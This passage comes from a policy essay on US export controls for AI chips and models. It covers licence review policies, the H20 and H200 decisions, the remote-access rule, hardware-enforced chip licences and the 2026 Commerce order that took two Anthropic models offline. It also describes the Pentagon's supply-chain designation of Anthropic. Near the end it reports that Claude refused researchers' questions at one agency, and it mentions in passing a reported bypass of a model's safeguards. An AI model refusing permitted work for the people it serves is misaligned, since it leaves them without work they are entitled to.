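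Restricting chips is also a crude way to control how AI is used, because the same chip can train a weapons model or a translation program. Officials who approve a sale seldom know which the buyer will train, so they base much of their decision on who the buyer is and what the buyer promises.

### How an export licence works

Suppose an American company wants to sell AI chips to a cloud company in China. It starts with the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 entries, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The entry for AI chips relies mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

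TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The exporter then checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that exporters need a licence to supply, even with many ordinary goods. Catch-all controls also require a licence for almost any item if the exporter knows, or has reason to suspect, that somebody will use it for a purpose such as making chemical weapons.

If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. Under a 1995 executive order, a department that does not respond within 30 days counts as having no objection. Disputes go up through a series of committees and can reach the president. The whole process is supposed to take 90 days, excluding several kinds of delay, but the exporter has to wait if the government takes longer.

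Whether an exporter gets a licence depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the exporter must justify approval, and very few applications succeed. Under case-by-case review, officials start with no stated preference. BIS can switch a product from one policy to another without a change in the statute.

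BIS can also require a licence without changing the list, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter. The letter covers a particular export and takes effect when the company receives it. The main advantage is speed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that new controls take time to develop, and that Chinese companies may stockpile chips if they see one coming. But a letter can also restrict one company and not its competitor, and outsiders may never see it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied the same method to a model in a letter to Anthropic.

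### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system of quotas. It exempted 18 allies and kept a presumption of denial for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country got 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), or about 50,000 chips like the H100. A country could get up to twice as much by making security commitments to the United States.

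The diffusion rule also let a company in most countries import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips, without a licence. Data centre operators could apply for approval to build abroad beyond the national quota. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that operators with the widest approval had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

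An importer could look up its country's quota, which it could not do under most of the policies that followed. But Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) called the scheme a "global rationing system" and warned that importers in each country were already racing to use the quota first. Officials had also decided which countries were trusted allies, and put India, Israel and Poland in the group with quotas.

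Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but BIS did not formally remove it until November 2026. For those 18 months, exporters relied on an announcement that officials could have withdrawn at any time. This was discretion in Davis's sense, because officials controlled the market by choosing not to act.

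### The H20 and the price of a licence

Nvidia repeatedly designed chips for China that fell just below the American thresholds. When BIS restricted the A100 and H100 in 2022, the company made slower versions, and after BIS restricted those in 2023, it made the H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. It reversed course in July, and in August it approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

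The Congressional Research Service points to two possible legal obstacles to that payment. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars BIS from charging a fee to consider or issue a licence. But the companies best placed to challenge the payment had little reason to sue, because they had just regained access to a large market.

BIS also used licences to bargain with China. In May 2025 it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell there. The companies had lost sales by July, when BIS dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. Export controls have always served foreign policy, so this was not clearly an abuse of the law, but the Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for concessions. A statute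 that requires licences to keep dangerous AI models off the market can and should prohibit such trades.

While Nvidia was negotiating, other exporters got no answer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*, officials told Reuters that the backlog of applications in August 2025 was the worst in more than 30 years. In 2023, BIS had taken an average of 38 days to process an application. Experienced staff had since left, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had reportedly told the others to limit their contact with companies, so exporters without access to senior officials could do little but wait.

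### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and that AMD could sell the comparable MI325X. According to JD Supra (2026), the government would receive a 25 percent fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out the decision on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau, provided that

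- the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and is already on sale in the United States;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below 50 percent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the exports do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them;
- the buyer screens its own customers and protects the chips against unauthorised remote use;
- an independent American laboratory tests a sample of each shipment in the United States.

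These conditions are fairly precise, and one of them is a quota. But AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit products they had already decided to allow. An applicant that meets every condition still gets only what BIS calls a "discretionary case-by-case licensing policy". The January rule adds no closed list of grounds for refusing a company that qualifies, and no formula for dividing the quota among buyers.

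The testing requirement may also let the government use an import duty to raise money that it could not lawfully raise with an export tax. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance. Factories in Taiwan make these chips, so a chip that must pass a test in the United States has to be imported before it can go to China.

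The administration defends the policy on economic and strategic grounds. Trump said it would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports. Kessler said in a BIS press release (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials also argue that the chips are generations behind the newest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). These are serious arguments, since Chinese developers who can't buy American chips have more reason to help Huawei improve its own. But lawmakers and expert witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 warned that the sales could greatly strengthen China's AI industry and military, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports.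 The administration went from refusing nearly all such sales to considering them, and it made this change without a vote in Congress or a period for public comment.

| Date | Change | Form | When the public could comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Worldwide quotas | Interim rule | Before companies had to comply |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Notice to the company | Never |
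| May 2025 | Quotas not enforced | Announcement | Never |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for 15 percent of proceeds | Terms of the approval | Never |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Final rule | Not before it took effect |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access | Interim rule | After it took effect |

### The licensing records

Export licensing records are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act lets certain members of Congress demand them. Two senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, did so in December 2025, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks (2025). On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the Act to publish records for December through May.

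Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved 879,868, about 26 percent. None had shipped by May 11, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. The approvals are therefore much better evidence of how officials used their discretion than of what China received.

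The approvals allowed Nvidia to sell 75,000 chips to Alibaba, 75,000 to Tencent and about as many to ByteDance. AMD got similar amounts for ByteDance and a Tencent subsidiary, and 75,000 for the ride-hailing company DiDi. Officials were probably applying a limit of 75,000 for each pair of seller and buyer, though the January rule contains no such limit. Such a limit would let a buyer with two suppliers get twice as much as a buyer with one. DiDi was approved for 99,780 chips in total, a third more than the figure for Alibaba, whose cloud business is far larger. The difference may simply reflect what the sellers asked for, but nobody outside the process could check.

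The records also raise doubts about the security review. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent, and all four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements. Nvidia likewise described strict conditions and limited volumes, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Without the reasons for each approval, it is hard to tell whether officials weighed the military links or overlooked them.

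Occasional disclosure can be selective. In 2021 another Republican, Michael McCaul, released about five months of licences for suppliers of Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, worth more than $100 billion. According to Asia Times' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers net billions in US tech licenses* (2021), the Commerce Department called this an "arbitrary snapshot" that risked politicising the process, and said that companies use only about half of all licences. The objection has some merit, because members of Congress choose when to publish and which months to include. Publishing the figures every quarter would remove that choice.

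Officials also have discretion over which companies to restrict. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling chips. According to a New York Times account summarised by Lau and colleagues, the agents continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed to the Entity List only on November 23, 2026, after weeks of press coverage.

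### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese developer that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them in another country. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. As BIS tightened its controls on sales to China, data centres multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours.

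BIS released an interim rule against this practice on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. This is the capacity of about 750 H100 chips, according to TechCrunch, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites. At 40 percent of full speed, they could perform in a year

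750 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

or about a tenth of the compute in Heron's main run. The limit is therefore low compared with what a frontier model needs, though a company could add up many months of rental or use the chips for something other than training.

The November rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts using them for a restricted customer, that counts as a new transfer and needs a licence, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence for the chips themselves, but companies based in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report each month. The Commerce secretary can add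 countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS justifies the controls by citing the danger that rented chips will speed up work on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

It is unclear whether the Act gives BIS this power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend the Act to remote access, and that the bill never became law. That support suggests BIS thought it needed the bill. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered some of these rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim, but because of it, companies that relied on the earlier advice may have to report themselves for past violations. It is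 also unclear who made the decisions. BIS's announcement (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Act puts the Commerce Department in charge.

Private companies do much of the daily work. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to restricted companies, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign they must resolve before shipping, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The legal test for knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. Because a data centre may lose its supply of chips if it accepts the wrong customer, but only one contract if it turns away an innocent one, cloud companies will probably refuse more people than the rule requires, and those people will have nobody to appeal to.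 The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract for rented chips soon after the rule appeared.

A duty to identify customers can be much lighter than a licensing requirement. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. This resembles registration, with the cloud company keeping the register. A drafter can leave out any need for permission, set the reporting threshold in computing power, and protect any provider that completes a published list of checks and keeps the records. Officials would then know who is renting large numbers of chips before they decide whether anyone needs a licence.

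### Chips that need a licence to run

An export licence does little to control chips once they have arrived. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the control into the hardware. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work. In the proposed design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that can read all data and instructions going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip.

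The second processor could enforce many kinds of rules. For example, it could let the chip run a large computation only if the chip holds a current licence, which would be a file with the authority's cryptographic signature. The processor can check the signature but cannot forge it. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processor block the chip unless it receives regular updates, perhaps every three months.

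A chip stops working when its licence expires unless the authority renews it, so the authority can shut the chip down without finding it or sending it a command. An official can therefore shut down a data centre by doing nothing, whereas under most laws a company keeps its licence until somebody revokes it.

The shorter the interval between renewals, the more leverage this gives. Suppose all of Alder's licences expire every 90 days and Alder begins a 52-day training run at a random point in the cycle. The chance of needing a renewal during the run is 52 ÷ 90, or 58 percent. If the licences expire every 30 days, Alder will need at least one renewal and usually two, and it could face a new demand each time, partway through training. Petrie and colleagues want the interval to be adjustable so that governments can tighten control in an emergency. Officials could also shorten it to put pressure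 on a developer, without changing any other rule.

A common rule set would reduce this danger. The chips would all run the same published program, which would issue or renew a licence for anyone who met its conditions, without an official handling each renewal. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source for anyone to inspect, and suggest that changes could require the consent of several parties, or even a group of states. An official who wanted to stop Alder would then have to persuade the other parties to change the rules for every chip. This works only if the rules cannot refer to Alder by name or to its chips' serial numbers.

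Petrie and colleagues classify operating licences as a discretionary form of enforcement, but they also raise the idea of "irrevocably allowed workloads". A drafter could use this idea to guarantee that a chip with an expired licence can still do small jobs, such as running a hospital's existing software, and loses only the ability to join thousands of other chips in a training run. The authority would also need a backup way to issue renewals, since a failed server or a stolen signing key could otherwise stop chips worldwide.

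None of this is ready to be required by law. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Chips already in use would also stay outside the system. Confirming a chip's approximate location is a more modest step, and Nvidia has begun to require it of some overseas cloud providers.

### Limiting discretion over chips

Published criteria would have prevented some of the unequal treatment in the H200 approvals. BIS could publish any limit per buyer, how it weighs links to a foreign military, and the grounds on which it may refuse a company that meets every condition. Is-informed letters need a separate rule that preserves BIS's useful power to act overnight. A statute could make each letter expire after 90 days unless BIS turns it into a public rule, and require BIS to send the same letter to every company that sells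 an equivalent product.

Quotas work best with a fixed rule for dividing them. Sharing in proportion to demand would have given every applicant 26 percent of what it asked for, but applicants would soon learn to ask for four times what they wanted. First come, first served starts a race, as the diffusion rule did. An equal cap for each buyer, counting purchases by its affiliates and from all suppliers, is probably the fairest simple method, although it gives small buyers more than they need and large ones less. Officials should not be able to raise one buyer's cap in return for a payment or a favour.

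BIS could publish a quarterly table showing each product and buyer, the quantities requested, approved and shipped, the grounds for each decision and how many days it took. Companies have a fair claim to keep prices and technical details secret, and delaying publication by a few months would protect pending sales. Regular figures would have revealed the 75,000 pattern while the policy was still in use.

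Congress may also want to review licences itself. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would give two committees 30 days to examine chip sales to China and possibly block them, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Roll Call (2026) reports that the bill passed his committee by 42 votes to 2 in January, despite White House opposition. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) compares it with how Congress oversees arms sales. That precedent is discouraging, because Congress has never stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution against it. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a committee or a single chamber cannot lawfully overrule an executive decision, and the president can veto a resolution that both chambers pass.

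If Congress reviewed individual licences, each exporter would also have another set of politicians to lobby. Congress would do better to review changes of policy, such as the move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The statute could require both chambers to approve any change that loosens controls before it takes effect, and guarantee a vote within 60 days. BIS could still tighten controls at once, but the tighter rule would lapse after a year unless both chambers approved it.

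## When existing powers are used as a licence: the United States in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, the kind it had used to restrict chip exports. To comply, the company shut off two of its AI models worldwide. Congress had passed no law requiring a licence to release a model, and an executive order President Trump had signed ten days earlier disclaimed any such requirement.

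### The executive order of June 2

The order came after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners only, in April. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and that an early, unsigned draft of the order would have made testing compulsory. Trump called off a signing ceremony on May 21 after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks phoned him, according to Semafor reporting relayed in Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). The version he signed on June 2 cut the review from 90 days to 30. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop frontier models, so they had an interest in a short review, but so did OpenAI, which supported the earlier draft.

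Under the Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. Press reports usually describe this as a 30-day review before public release, but the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else gets it. A developer that went through the whole process could therefore wait 30 days and then a second period with no fixed end.

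Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in its section on model testing "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as the source of a licensing power, but it does not forbid them to use powers they already have under other laws, all of which section 5(a) expressly preserves. One of these was the commerce secretary's authority to require export licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

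Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried about how much discretion the order gave the director of the National Security Agency. He warned in KURV's *Trump Signs An Executive Order That Invites Vetting Of Top AI Models* that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. The government did act against Anthropic, but it used a different power.

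### The letter of June 12 and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreign employees in its own American offices. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

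Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials expected this and wanted to block Fable for all users. The evidence is indirect but fairly good. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. An official concerned only with foreign users would have had less reason to say this.

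Six days later, members of Congress wrote to the department to ask about the order. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they relied on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts to describe the order's legal basis.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He also let foreign employees of Anthropic and those organisations use it. He kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable went back on sale the next day. Its customers had been without it for 19 days, more than a third of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead.

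Anthropic made several promises in return. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw a letter in which Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. He reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promised government testers earlier access to important new models, advance copies of the company's threat reports and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

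Early access to the models and their safeguards is clearly connected to the danger that worried officials. Free computing power for research has a weaker connection, which an authority would have to explain under the rule from the Nollan case. Anthropic describes the commitments as partly existing work and partly its own proposals, and may have been glad to make them. But it was negotiating while its most powerful models were off the market, and the commitments are not part of any licence that a court or a competitor could examine.

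### Two accounts of the danger

The official explanation of the order has come mainly from David Sacks and Jeffrey Kessler. Sacks had left his post as White House AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a presidential council. Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to a House committee in July. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out Sacks's version, and S&P Global (2026) reports Kessler's. Anthropic gave its own version on June 12, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and again on June 30.

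| Question | Government's account | Anthropic's account | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could users do by getting around Fable's safeguards? | Operate a cyberweapon, according to Sacks | Find a few minor software flaws and, in one case, get code to exploit one | Which description is closer to the truth |
| Could people do the same with other models? | Sacks and Kessler stressed Fable's own risk | Yes, with every model it tried, including much weaker ones | Anthropic ran the comparison itself |
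| Did officials ask for a fix first? | Yes, and Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | Neither statement mentions such a request | What each side asked for and offered |
| Who assessed the risk? | The government, independently | Officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass | What tests officials had done before they sent the letter |

Anthropic's comparison would be strong evidence if an independent party confirmed it. If older models could do everything described in the report, then blocking Fable didn't keep that ability from anyone. But the company chose the tests and had a lot of money at stake. Its first statement was also milder than its second. On June 12 it described a demonstration that found known vulnerabilities, but it didn't add until June 30 that Fable had written code to exploit one of them.

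The bypass came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, but said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". When a committee member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. These results do not settle the dispute, because even strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap.

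The fix is awkward for both sides. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and the government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. If the danger had been as grave as Sacks claimed, a new filter would probably not have been enough. But if Anthropic could build the filter in about two weeks, it could have offered to before the order. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers, so the public loses something even if the original fault was minor.

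### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

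Neither provision fits the order well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services has a factual basis, given what these models can reportedly do. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person in every country. Section 4817 also applies to technologies that several departments have jointly identified, but Kessler told the House that the order had no interagency review. The Commerce Department might reply that it has publicly listed AI as a candidate for such controls since 2018.

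The harder question is what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. There are three possible answers.

A model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, are the easiest part of it to treat as an export, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic keeps Fable's weights on computers it controls, and customers never receive them. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the fault.

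Fable's answers might also count as "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack could meet that definition, and Rozenshtein finds this arguable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not say which answers were dangerous or which controlled items they would help anyone make. If only some answers are dangerous, a ban on all access is justified only if Anthropic's filters fail to block the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

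For nearly all of Fable's users, the order restricted access itself. As with rented chips, BIS had advised that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release of it. The House seems to have read the law the same way, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use.

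The department's best answer is probably that access allows distillation. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the responses, so access may let it copy some of the model's abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese companies do this. *Harvard Law Review* replies that an engineer can likewise work backwards from an ordinary finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is good but not perfect, since a company that distils a model wants its abilities and does not need to recover its code.

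Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written before the letter became public, notes that BIS had sent private letters to chip companies fairly regularly, but that nobody had used this method so broadly. It adds that one-off private letters may be the government's only option if it will not consider wider safety rules for AI.

These writers disagree less than they seem to. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", but he too thinks it is far from clear that remote use is an export. The department therefore probably exceeded its powers in applying the order to ordinary customers, but had a stronger legal basis for applying it to foreign employees with access to the weights.

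No court had time to decide this before the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may have left little for a judge to rule on. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, complied and negotiated. A company losing sales every day will usually do the same, so officials can get much of what they want from an order that might not survive in court.

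### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but did not release it to the public. OpenAI said it had shown the model to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Officials approved access customer by customer during this preview, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model's main version, Sol, to the public on July 9, after the administration approved it.

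OpenAI's announcement cited no statute or order requiring the 13-day wait. The company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. But it called the limited preview the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. Fable was still off the market that day, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing could delay the release further. This is de facto licensing, even though officials only made a request.

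The order's voluntary framework did not exist yet. The White House finished it by the August 1 deadline, an official confirmed to CBS News without describing its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the tests and the threshold are classified but the framework is not, yet the White House did not publish it. Conner found that it still had not done so by October.

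OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so they knew more about how to satisfy the government than a new company could learn from any public document. Officials may have consulted them only because they build the most capable models, but the secrecy still gives established companies an advantage over newcomers.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

When the June letter arrived, Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon. The Pentagon had begun using Claude in March 2025, and that September it insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company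 a "supply chain risk" under two statutes.

The designation lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic can still sell to everyone else, so this does not amount to requiring a licence to release a model. But Hegseth applied the designation after Anthropic refused a contract term, and it gave officials a way to punish that refusal by restricting the company's other customers.

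Courts have reached opposite results under the two statutes. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under section 3252 of title 10, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The Act's definition of a supply chain risk extends to "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, and the majority found that no hostile motive was required. The majority also held that the Pentagon's failure to follow the procedure the Act requires before designating the company was harmless.

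The Pentagon had some evidence for its concern. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. A military can reasonably worry about software that might refuse an instruction during a battle. But the dissenting judge thought the Act required malicious intent, and Anthropic argues that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor.

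The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The California judge's permanent injunction protects Anthropic under one statute, but the government only had to win once, as *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) remarks, and the Pentagon can still exclude the company under the other statute.

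Officials also considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents make companies put government orders first. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. *Harvard Law Review* considers two further powers, over economic emergencies and foreign technology, and finds that neither would have clearly supported the June order.

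| Existing power | What officials can do with it | Main obstacle to using it to block a model |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Require an export licence by private letter, with immediate effect | Remote use may not be an export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings with foreigners after the president declares an emergency | An exemption for "informational materials", which may cover a model's answers |
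| Order on foreign information technology (2019) | Restrict technology from foreign adversaries | It targets imports |
| Supply-chain laws | Keep a company's products out of government contracts | They do not cover private sales |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first; collect information | It suits an order to supply a model better than an order to withhold one |

### An emergency measure or a standing practice

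One can read the June order as a one-off response to an emergency. Anthropic had just released a model with unusual hacking ability, a credible company had reported a way around the model's safeguards, and the government had not yet set up its new testing process. Officials had no other quick way to act, and they lifted the controls once Anthropic had added a filter. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

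The September accord gives this reading some support. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan that relies on independent audits and companies' internal controls, and concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The administration could have asked Congress for a permanent licensing system that autumn if it had wanted one.

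The emergency reading explains the letter of June 12 fairly well, but it explains what followed less well. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, though OpenAI had shown them the model in advance, as they said they wanted. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the licence, and Anthropic's promises to him cover future models. In July, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler treated the June order as a precedent, replying that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" and that developers tempted to skip the executive order's process were now aware of it.

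The accord is compatible with that too, because it has no legal force and cannot remove a power that Congress granted by statute. Developers will also remember what happened to Fable when they decide whether to "volunteer".

Some of Anthropic's defenders suspect that officials were punishing a company they disliked. Hegseth celebrated the order, and the department did not explain publicly why it had chosen Anthropic. The California ruling makes the suspicion more reasonable, but it concerned a different department and decision. The restrictions on OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, count somewhat against the suspicion. Without the written reasons for the June order, outsiders can't tell whether it was a response to a real emergency or retaliation. If the order was justified, the secrecy also hurts the officials who made it.

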